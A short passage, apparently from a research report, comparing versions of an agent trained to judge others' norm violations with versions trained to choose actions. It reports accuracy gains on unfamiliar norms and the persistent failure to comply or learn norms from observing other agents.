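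A version trained only to judge others' moves was right about 80% of the time on unfamiliar norms, up from 53%, yet it still never completed an episode without a violation. Getting better at recognising breaches was not enough to make it comply. The comparison with the versions that learned to choose actions is not quite fair, because those had first trained on examples of successful play and the judging version had not. Even the best version hardly revised its beliefs after watching other agents. It had become better at applying a norm to a given record of events, but not at discovering one from other agents' behaviour.
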